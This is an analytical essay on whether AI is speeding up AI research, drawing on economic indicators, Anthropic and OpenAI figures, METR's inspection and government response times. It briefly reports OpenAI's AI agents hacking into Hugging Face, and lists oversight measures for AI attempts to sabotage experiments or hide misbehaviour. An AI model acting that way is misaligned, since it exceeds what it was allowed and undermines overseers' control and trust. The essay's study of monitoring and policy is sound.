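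That result is some evidence against the view that markets already expect an acceleration, but it is based on few releases. Other news also moves bond yields over a period of weeks. A release can also disappoint investors who expected a better model, so yields may fall even as the technology improves.

Real interest rates were high in July 2026 but not decisively outside their historical range, according to Stanford's tracker, which measures them by the yield on ten-year inflation-protected government bonds. A modest increase in expected growth could explain the high rates, but so could heavy government borrowing, tighter monetary policy, or companies competing for money to pay for data centres.

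That last explanation is easy to confuse with a forecast of rapid growth, because heavy borrowing by AI companies can raise interest rates even if the investment eventually fails. Rates could also rise because the Federal Reserve wants to slow inflation. In October 2026, consumer prices were 3.8% higher than a year earlier by the Fed's preferred measure, and Brown notes that the strong growth figures gave it more room to raise rates. Yields on ordinary bonds also include expected inflation, so only yields on inflation-protected bonds come close to testing the theory.

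### Share prices and borrowing

Share prices are an ambiguous signal of optimism about AI because faster growth affects them in two opposite ways. It raises companies' future profits, but also the interest rate at which investors discount those profits. In a simple formula, a share is worth next year's payout divided by r − g, where r is the return investors require and g is the growth rate of payouts. The effect of faster growth depends on θ, the number of percentage points r rises for each one-point rise in g. If θ is 1, r and g rise by the same amount and the price does not change. If θ is 2, r rises twice as much as g, so expectations of faster growth lower prices across the stock market.

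Shares in AI companies can rise even without an economic acceleration if investors expect those companies to take a larger part of total profits. A company could become much more valuable by taking customers from other software firms while the economy grew at 2%.

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, while statisticians were raising their estimates of American growth and productivity. Investors may have become less hopeful about what AI will earn. They may also have worried about higher interest rates, or about whether companies could keep financing their data centres, without changing their minds about the technology. No one can tell which explanation is right from a share price alone. Soto and colleagues describe a more general gap between financial markets, which react strongly to changes in the story about AI, and data on output and jobs, which show few signs of broad change.

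AI companies' borrowing costs are a more limited indicator. A lender gets back the same amount whether AI makes the borrower fairly profitable or comes to dominate the world economy, but may lose most of the money if AI disappoints. The extra interest that AI companies pay over the government's rate therefore mostly reflects the risk of failure. A rise in that premium would suggest that investors fear a bust, but a low premium would not mean that they expect explosive growth.

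### How far to trust investors

Unlike most people who write about AI, investors have a strong reason to get forecasts right. Someone convinced that an acceleration was five years away could bet that long-term bond prices would fall. The bet would make money as soon as other investors came to agree, even if the acceleration had not yet begun.

However, other investors might take years to agree, and the position could lose money every month until then. Large investors have to explain such losses to their clients, so few people may be willing to make the trade. A small group of well-informed investors may not have enough money to move the government bond market.

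The theory also assumes that the people who buy bonds expect to become richer themselves. If they expect AI to threaten their jobs and enrich only a few companies and their owners, they may save more, which pushes interest rates down. Interest rates could therefore look the same whether bond buyers fear for their jobs or expect nothing from AI.

Finally, bond prices cannot reflect progress that a company keeps secret, even though they can combine scattered information very well, because bond traders know no more about that progress than other outsiders do.

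### Readings that fit either hypothesis

The ordinary productivity growth of 2026 is consistent with both a gradual and a fast AI transition. Supporters of the gradual view can explain it by saying that firms have bought AI but are still learning to use it, while those who expect a fast transition would not predict large gains in the rest of the economy until AI companies have automated their own research. The 2026 data are evidence against the claim that AI is already transforming the whole economy, but few supporters of either view make that claim.

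The investment boom is just as ambiguous. A company needs more data centres whether it expects steadily growing sales to businesses or plans to run millions of AI researchers, and its accounts record the same chips at the same price in both cases. A fall in investment would be a little more informative because it would slow both kinds of expansion, but companies could still improve their software using the computers they already own.

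The record-low labour share and fairly high real interest rates can each be explained without AI. The fall in AI stock prices could mean that investors overestimated how quickly customers would adopt AI, which fits the view that AI will change the economy gradually. It could also mean that investors are watching sales while the important change is happening in research.

National accounts would barely change if an AI company automated its own research. Every indicator in Nordhaus's and Stanford's lists could stay the same until the company started using the results externally.

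## What can be seen of acceleration inside AI companies

If an AI company automated its own research, its staff would know long before any economist did. Outsiders would have to rely on tests of the models it releases, what it publishes about itself, and any inspectors it lets in. This evidence improved a great deal in 2026. It suggests that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic roughly doubled while American productivity figures looked ordinary, and that the public did not get an independent estimate until about a year after the acceleration began.

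### What a company could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed 14 measures. Until then, most of the evidence came from benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. These mainly cover programming, and a high score doesn't show how much work a company has handed over to AI. The table lists the measures most relevant to whether research is speeding up.

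| Measure | What it would reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Real research is longer and less clearly defined |
| Trials of people, AI, and both together | Whether people still add anything | Expensive, and results depend on the tasks and people chosen |
| Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think they work | People estimate this badly |
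| Researchers' time, logged by software | Whether they have moved from doing research to directing and checking AI | Company priorities can also change how they spend time |
| Number of researchers | Whether fewer people can do the work | May keep rising until automation is nearly complete |
| Computing power by use | Whether AI agents inside the company use a growing share | Tells competitors a lot |
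| Capital share of research spending | Whether computers are replacing labour | Also rises when training runs get bigger |
| Actions AI may take without approval | How far the company trusts AI to work alone | Practice may differ from the rules |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | Whether AI software is improving faster | Does not show why |

Most of the others concern human oversight, such as how often faulty AI-written code gets past review and how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour.

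The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing. A company that spends $2 billion a year on research staff and $6 billion on computing for research has a capital share of 75%. If it triples its spending on computing and keeps the same staff, the share rises to 90%. The rise would be the same whether the new computers were training a larger model or running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest combining the capital share with a breakdown of computing by use. If AI agents working for the company's researchers took a growing part of the total, and customers a shrinking part, automation would be the more likely explanation.

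Time logs are a more direct measure of how the work has changed. If researchers once spent most of the day writing code and running experiments, and now spend most of it giving AI systems instructions and checking the results, AI has taken over part of the job. The number of researchers is a much worse measure, because people who do the tasks AI can't do become more valuable as AI takes over the rest. A company might therefore keep hiring researchers until shortly before it needed hardly any.

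Many of these measures are also late, because they record automation that has already happened. Test scores can give earlier warning, but nobody knows how to use them to reliably forecast how much research AI will do.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives detailed figures on the company's own automation, with data up to May 2026. Anthropic later proposed three regular public measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI released two reports in 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November.

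| Company figure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: new code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic: research work AI does with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Anthropic: Claude's success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| OpenAI: agents' unaided success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
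| OpenAI: agents' unaided success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI: median researcher's daily use of AI agents, at list prices | Over $600 (August 2026) | $2,400 (October 2026) |

The code figure counts lines that Anthropic merged into its main codebase and could trace to Claude. The company's leaders have given a higher figure, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Both figures measure the share of code that Claude wrote, but people still chose nearly all of the goals.

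The rise from 1% to 26% in five months is the most striking result in the table because it concerns research as a whole, but it depends on what Anthropic counts as "high-level" supervision. It is also hard to extrapolate. A straight line through the two figures reaches 100% in November 2027. An S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, passes 90% around January 2027 if it is drawn through the same points. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's forecast, based on Anthropic's data, that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do almost all of it by the end of that year. This is close to the straight-line projection. If the last few tasks are much harder than the rest, both projections put automation too early.

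According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models. The overall rate can therefore rise without the agents improving. If agents did only these two kinds of task and the share of monitoring rose from a quarter to a half, the overall success rate would go from about 39% to 52%. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures do not isolate improvements in ability.

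The median researcher, at $2,400 a day, would use about $600,000 worth of AI in a working year. The researcher at the 90th percentile, at $23,000 a day, would use nearly $6 million worth. These figures are at customer prices, and OpenAI's own costs are probably lower. The dollar value of use can also rise because researchers switch to a more expensive model. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents, which suggests that the agents are useful, though the question was hypothetical.

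By August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. Very little of their output went into high-level planning, and more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI also gave an example of how figures on computing power can mislead. In August it placed security restrictions on its most capable models, a class it calls Astra. Over the next week, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on those models fell by 59%. But its researchers moved most of the work to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. An official who tracked only the most capable models would have seen a sharp slowdown, even though total computing power for reinforcement learning hardly changed.

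### What outside tests add

Outsiders can check some of this by testing released models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times people on various tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. By this measure, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, models could do tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, tasks that take 12 hours. Anthropic estimates that this length has recently doubled about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven months.

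The evidence for an acceleration is that the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete fell from seven months to four, which means progress on this measure became about 75% faster. If the doubling time had stayed constant, longer tasks alone would not have shown an acceleration. By spring 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were long enough, and could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least 16 hours.

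In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The models did poorly on tasks that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

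Epoch AI found a similar division in test results. Progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It had not clearly sped up on a fourth, but Epoch AI had too little early data on that test to be sure.

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgment directly. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, took a direction that turned out badly, and had several models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Such a model could be a useful adviser but could not yet replace the researcher, because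 nobody knows in advance which choices will turn out badly.

### Why more automation need not mean faster progress

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This figure measures an input to research, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same.

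The figure suggests that engineers now use code differently. Suppose coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Instant coding would then only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code, as with the consultant's reports. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes this point. An eightfold rise means that engineers are writing much more code per project, doing different projects, or both. They may be testing many more ideas without finding good ones much more often.

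Research also needs computing power. If computing power has two thirds of the weight and labour one third, as in the case Ho and Whitfill considered, then without more computing power, eight times as much research labour only doubles the pace of progress, and four times as much raises it by about 60%. Individual researchers can therefore report large gains while the company as a whole gains much less.

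The reported gains may be too high as well. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower than the fourfold gain its staff reported in March 2026. In a 2025 METR experiment, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Models have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date, but people may still be bad at judging their own speed. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey was weak evidence about risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR still runs its own surveys because they are cheap and can cover questions that would be very hard to study in other ways (METR, 2026).

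When AI speeds up one stage of the work, the next can become a bottleneck. Anthropic's staff now produce code faster than people can review it, and come up with more ideas than the company can pursue. OpenAI reports that agents have relieved another bottleneck by helping researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell at several teams' advice sessions for such problems, and one team has ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

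An acceleration can stay hidden until very late if people still do one of the research tasks. By the weak-link formula given earlier, AI that did 95% of research tasks could make research at most 20 times as fast, and AI that did 99% could make it at most 100 times as fast. That rise of four percentage points in automation would look minor, even though the limit had risen fivefold. Chan and colleagues describe a company where people still set the overall direction of research. Its automation could look almost complete while progress remained fairly slow, and progress could then speed up sharply once AI took over that last task.

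### Measuring the acceleration itself

An observer has to measure the results of research to see whether it is speeding up. The most direct proposed measure is how much less computing power a company needs each year to reach a fixed level of performance. If the amount needed normally falls to a third of its previous level each year, but one year falls to a ninth, the company has made two years of progress in that year.

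This measure has problems too. A company may need to train extra models to calculate it. Some improvements, such as the transformer, also increase efficiency more at larger scales. In one comparison that Chan and colleagues cite, switching to the transformer made training about 6 times more efficient at one scale and 26 times more efficient at a scale 30 times larger. A company that only bought more computers might therefore appear to have better ideas. Even when a gain in efficiency is real, the measure doesn't show whether AI or people produced it.

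The best outside estimate so far uses test scores instead. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

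This interval understates how much the estimate depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. The index also has no natural unit, so gaining ten points in one year instead of two means twice the progress only if a point represents the same improvement at high scores as at low ones. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

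METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If progress is now twice as fast as before, this means it would have been 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it will compound is uncertain. The comparison between two periods shows that the average pace rose, but not whether each improvement is making the next one come sooner. A growth spurt of the kind Cunningham and colleagues describe could look the same at this stage.

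### Who could have seen it

The acceleration was much easier to see from inside AI companies. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and that its rate did not otherwise change. That explanation is hard to defend once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. If specialists who test AI models were surprised, a finance ministry would have had little chance of spotting the acceleration from public test scores.

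Much of the evidence is still secret. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can see METR's main conclusions but can't check some of the evidence behind them.

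Anthropic's safety policy contains a warning threshold that depends on these measurements. As Cotra explains, the company reaches it when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Anthropic was less definite in the confidential version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There it put its central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the overall speedup had passed two. METR calculated from the confidential figures that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

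METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. The uncertainty range is 1.3 to 3, so all of these statements can be honest. A threshold of exactly two is hard to apply when nobody can measure the pace to within 30%, and in practice the company has a lot of freedom to decide when it has crossed it.

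METR published its estimate on 5 November 2026, about 13 months after the start of the faster period. That delay may be acceptable when the pace of progress has doubled. It would be much more serious on the path in the section on fast transitions, where the pace more than doubles between months 15 and 17 after full automation. By the end of an 11-week inspection that began in month 15, the first measurements would be badly out of date. Inspectors would need to be inside the company continuously, which Anthropic says it plans to arrange with evaluators from several organisations.

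### What the law requires, and what companies object to

Governments have begun to regulate how AI companies use their own models, but mostly without asking how fast the companies' research is going. California's SB 53 requires each large AI developer to publish its approach to "managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models" (quoted in Chan and colleagues). Developers must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of that risk, which the state keeps confidential. But the law defines catastrophic risk by harms such as mass deaths or very large financial damage, so a company whose research had tripled in speed could comply without reporting the speedup if it judged the risk of such harm to be low.

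New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows the Californian law but gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report safety incidents. Neither law requires companies to report the pace of research.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider when they assess the most serious risks, and signatories report on their models to the EU's AI Office. The AI Act itself mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point, so it is unclear how far the Act covers a system that a company uses only for its own research, the case that matters most in a fast transition.

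None of these rules requires regular figures on the share of research AI does, the computing power its agents use, or the yearly gain in efficiency. OpenAI says that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Anthropic publishes its measures partly so that governments can see more. Until a law requires such figures, each company can choose its own definitions and stop publishing when the figures become awkward. Between September and November, OpenAI changed how it estimates success rates, probably for good reasons, but the change makes the two reports harder to compare.

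Companies object to fuller disclosure mainly because they want to protect their secrets. This objection is strongest for details of training methods and for a full breakdown of computing power, which would show competitors what a company is working on. The capital share reveals much less because it is a single percentage. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies send the more sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and that governments publish only industry totals. But industry-wide figures could hide an acceleration at a single company, so officials would still have to look at each company's figures.

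Cost is a weaker objection to most of the useful measures. Companies already keep accounts of their computing and research spending, and they can survey their staff cheaply. Time-tracking software, systems for detecting sabotage, and repeated training runs would cost considerably more, and employees may not want software monitoring their screens.

Companies can also manipulate the figures. A company that feared regulation could classify AI agents' work as ordinary testing, while one about to sell shares might overstate its automation. Lines of code are especially easy to inflate. Publishing several measures makes manipulation harder, because a company would have to distort its spending, staff time and test results consistently, and outside auditors could compare them with its records. Auditors with full access could also report to a government in confidence, which would largely address Anthropic's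 concern about helping its competitors.

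## How fast governments can act, and what can be prepared in advance

A government that learned of an acceleration early would still have to agree on a response and carry it out. In recent cases this has taken from two months to more than six years. The slowest step was recognising the problem in some cases, and passing a law or getting money to people in others.

### Five responses, timed

The table counts time from the first event that called for a response. For the two recessions, the count starts in the month the American economy peaked. For the European Union's AI Act, it starts with the European Commission's policy paper of February 2020. For the White House accord on AI, it starts in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked into another company, Hugging Face.

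| Response | Recognising | Deciding | Implementing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment relief, 2020 | 3 weeks | 8 days | 25–50 days to first payments | 2–3 months |
| US tax rebates, 2008 | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 11 weeks to first payments | 4 months |
| US stimulus law, 2009 | 13 months | 3 weeks | 7 months to use a quarter of the money | 21 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 14 months | 37 months | 26 months to enforcement powers | 6.4 years |
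| White House AI accord, 2026 | 2 months | 1 week | 3–4 months to the deadlines | 6 months |

Governments can act before economists declare a recession. In 2020, Congress passed its main relief law ten weeks before the official announcement that a recession had begun in February. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) dates American recessions, and it took four months to make that announcement, probably its fastest ever, according to Diebold's *Fastest-Ever NBER Recession Dating* (2020). Since 1980, the committee has taken an average of about seven months to announce the start of a recession and 15 months to announce the end, based on the dates in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements*. The committee values accuracy over speed, but the difference suggests that an upturn takes longer to confirm than a downturn.

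In 2008, policymakers saw that the economy was weakening long before they saw how badly. President Bush proposed tax rebates in January, a few weeks after the economy peaked, and Congress passed them within a month. The stimulus law of February 2009 was more than four times as large, but it came a year later, after a banking collapse and a change of president. Even when NBER announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier, GDP figures still showed higher output in the first half of 2008 than at the end of 2007, according to a column in The Jordan Times. With AI, a government could similarly prepare promptly for a small acceleration, then take another year to realise that it was a large one.

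In 2020, the slow step was delivering the money. Congress added $600 a week to existing unemployment benefits, created benefits for self-employed people and others who normally don't qualify, and gave 13 more weeks to people whose benefits had run out. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021) reports that states took an average of 25 days to make their first payments of the $600 supplement, 38 days for the new benefits, and 50 days for the extension. The quickest took 3 days and the slowest 111. Many people waited longer than these averages suggest. The standard for ordinary benefits is to pay at least 87% of people within 21 days. Auditors examined 12 states closely, and none of the nine that could supply data met that standard for the newly eligible group.

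New claims had risen to ten times their normal level within three weeks. The auditors blamed the delays on outdated computer systems, too few staff, and late and unclear federal guidance. States with modern systems set up the new programmes "significantly faster", according to Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021), though those states may also have been better run in other ways.

A comparison within the same law better indicates how much existing tools mattered. The tax authority began sending one-off payments of up to $1,200 about two weeks after the law passed, because it already had income records and bank details for most households. It had also sent similar payments in 2008, when the first ones took 11 weeks. For simple cash payments, the records and some practice seem to have saved weeks or months.

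Speed also made improper payments more likely. Two fifths of the states skipped required checks for them, and the auditors estimated that at least $39.2 billion was at risk. That figure is a rough estimate because it applies an assumed error rate of 10% to $392 billion of spending.

The EU had to build almost everything from scratch. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations. The Act came into force in August 2024, its obligations for general-purpose models applied a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Much of the last stage was a deliberate grace period. But between March 2024, when the European Parliament approved the Act, and spring 2026, the length of software tasks that the best models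 could handle grew from minutes to many hours.

Voluntary action can be much faster. The idea for the White House accord came from a conversation at a state dinner between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the Speaker of the House. President Trump and participating companies signed the accord the following week, on 29 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, describes a one-page document with no penalties or timeline, which Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Read the deal*.

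The dates came two months later. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies promise to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work, so the six months in the table measure how long the companies need to start, rather than how long it takes to improve safety.

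In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI about two months after Anthropic launched its Mythos model, whose abilities had alarmed officials. The order asks companies to let the government examine their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

### Ten years, three years or nine months

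Suppose the time from the first signal of an AI transition to its major effects is ten years, three years or nine months. The next table compares how long the responses above took with each of these periods, assuming that governments work no faster than they did in those cases.

| Action, and the time it takes | Ten years | Three years | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive law (6.4 years) | In time, with 3.6 years for corrections | 3.4 years late | Far too late |
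| Rebuilding benefit systems and statistics (several years) | In time | Partly done | Has to exist already |
| Large spending law (21 months) | In time | In time | A year late |
| Voluntary promises by companies (6 months) | Useful first step | Useful stopgap | In place, but untested |
| Cash through existing systems (2–3 months) | In time | In time | In time |
| Powers already in law (4 months in the invented case at the start) | In time | In time | In time |

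Responding in the nine-month case would be harder than the table suggests. Even a five-point jump in growth would not stand out in official figures until the tenth month, so a government would have to act on some other signal. Congress moved within weeks in 2020 because the pandemic was obvious and almost everyone agreed that people needed money. If a report said that AI research had sped up fourfold, people would probably disagree about what that meant.

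Some measures help only if the transition is slow, even if the government starts early. Anthropic's policy framework proposes investment accounts that give every American a share in the gains from AI. If an account opens with $1,000 and earns 7% a year, it holds about $1,970 after ten years, $1,225 after three, and $1,050 after nine months. Anthropic accepts that such accounts could not make up for losing a job permanently in the near future.

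### Benefits and taxes that start by themselves

Congress could save time by deciding in advance what will trigger a response. It did this in 1970, when it created a programme that extends unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high. Anthropic says the programme's triggers "can fire late and unevenly", and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well. Anthropic suggests making the extension automatic and uniform across states.

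Its wider framework groups policies by the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would prepare. At about 10%, it would expand benefits, and Anthropic would also support rules on how fast firms may replace workers, as long as they apply to every firm. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the government would need new taxes and long-term income support.

Unemployment is familiar and measured often, but it could miss a large change. In the substantial scenario for 2030 described earlier, labour's share of income falls by about four points but unemployment stays below 5%, so neither higher tier would apply. In the extreme scenario, unemployment would probably reach a 10% trigger only in the last year or so before 2030. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income too.

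Governments might need a tax that rises automatically because they generally tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose the rates are 30% and 15%. If labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, tax revenue drops from 24% of output to about 22%. If output also grows by a third, revenue still rises by about a fifth, but the government may have to support far more people. A law could raise the tax on capital whenever labour's share stayed below a set level for a year. Anthropic lists higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use as possibilities, but says it isn't ready to recommend any of them.

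Any trigger has to balance false alarms against late ones. Suppose growth normally averages 2%, with the quarterly variation that Kahn and Rich reported, but has a 5% chance each year of jumping to 7%. The government checks every quarter whether growth over the past four quarters has passed a threshold, and each month of delay after a jump costs $20 billion.

| Threshold | A false alarm about every | Alarm after a real jump | Expected yearly cost if a false alarm costs $10 billion | Expected yearly cost if it costs $100 billion |
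|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 years | Month 7 | $10 billion | $34 billion |
| 5% | 7 years | Month 10 | $11 billion | $24 billion |
| 6% | 18 years | Month 13 | $14 billion | $19 billion |

(The alarm dates ignore noise after the jump and allow a month for publication.)

The best threshold depends on what the government will do when the alarm goes off. If a false alarm would do little harm, the government should accept one every four years to get an earlier warning. If it would do a lot of harm, a higher threshold is better, even though the alarm goes off six months later. The government can also use both thresholds, taking small steps such as testing payment systems at 4% and making large payments or tax changes at 6%. In a nine-month transition, only the 4% alarm would go off in time.

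Triggers based on what AI can do are harder to write. RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn against letting them set off a policy response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and many tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. People disagree about what it means when AI reaches a threshold, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. The RAND researchers prefer thresholds that prompt officials to reconsider their assumptions, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

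That threshold may be close. The straight line drawn earlier through Anthropic's figures for research that AI does with only high-level supervision passes 50% in January 2027, though the two definitions differ, so the comparison is rough. A compulsory review is less likely than an automatic rule to produce a bad response, but it uses up some of the time the trigger was supposed to save.

### Standing powers, plans and faster offices

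Chan and colleagues propose putting powers into law in advance so that a government could use them within weeks. A regulator could require certain safety measures before a company continues automated research, limit how much its systems may improve in a given period, or pause particular research jobs in a data centre. These powers would reduce the time needed to decide on a response. Officials or accredited auditors could also work permanently inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors do at power plants, which would help the government recognise an acceleration sooner.

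Contingency plans cost less and don't commit a government to act. Chan and colleagues want plans for severe job losses, international instability and loss of control over AI systems, along with war games to test them. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. A plan can settle in advance which agency leads, which legal powers it has and what data it needs, but it can't make up for missing staff or a payment system that doesn't work.

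More money for statistics would help governments recognize an acceleration. Anthropic wants larger budgets for the statistical agencies, regular surveys about AI and a small government unit that tracks AI's effects industry by industry and warns when a response is needed. These measures could produce better adoption figures and would give someone the job of combining weak signals that agencies now see separately, but confirming a one-point rise in growth would still take years.

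Governments could also use AI to work faster. In the first invented case at the start, the measure came 3 months late. If AI helped officials confirm the acceleration in 5 months instead of 9, and get the new agency running in 8 months instead of 15, the measure would be ready 8 months early, even if the legislature took just as long. The US government has begun with simpler tasks, launching America.gov in September, a chatbot that helps people find government services and may soon let them apply for a first passport without an in-person visit.

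But many delays don't depend on the amount of work. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the example of the first American Covid vaccine. The key meeting on its approval took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. An AI system could have read the trial data in minutes, but that would not have brought the meeting forward. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start now on removing unnecessary obstacles to using AI, before they need it urgently.

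Some delays in government decisions are worth keeping. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the 20th century at ten times its actual speed, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Notice periods and public consultation also give people a chance to object before a government makes a mistake.

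### The case for waiting

One argument for waiting is that the forecasts are unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years sooner than in a survey a year earlier. The date for full automation of work moved from 2164 to 2116. A government that had planned around the first survey would have had to redo its plans after the second.

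Acting on a wrong forecast can also do harm that is easy to overlook. Compliance rules can favour large companies over start-ups, discourage open models and hinder the use of AI to defend against cyberattacks. Some of the harm can't be measured, because nobody knows how many inventions researchers never pursued. The harm from acting too late would be dramatic and easy to blame on someone, so politicians may give it too much weight. Sarma and colleagues add that the possibility of catastrophe, if taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precaution. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, partly because he sees the United States as in a race with China in which finishing second counts as losing.

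Emergency powers can also be abused. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow research at every company except one it favours. That danger exists even if AI progress never accelerates, because the powers would already exist. Clear criteria, court review and an expiry date would reduce it, though each could make the powers slower to use.

Rules written later can use better information. The original AI Act proposal did not address the technology that soon became the main concern, and legislators had to change it while negotiating. Sarma and colleagues think policy can respond to effects on unemployment and wages as they appear, provided that disruption takes years and the government has already built systems for delivering help.

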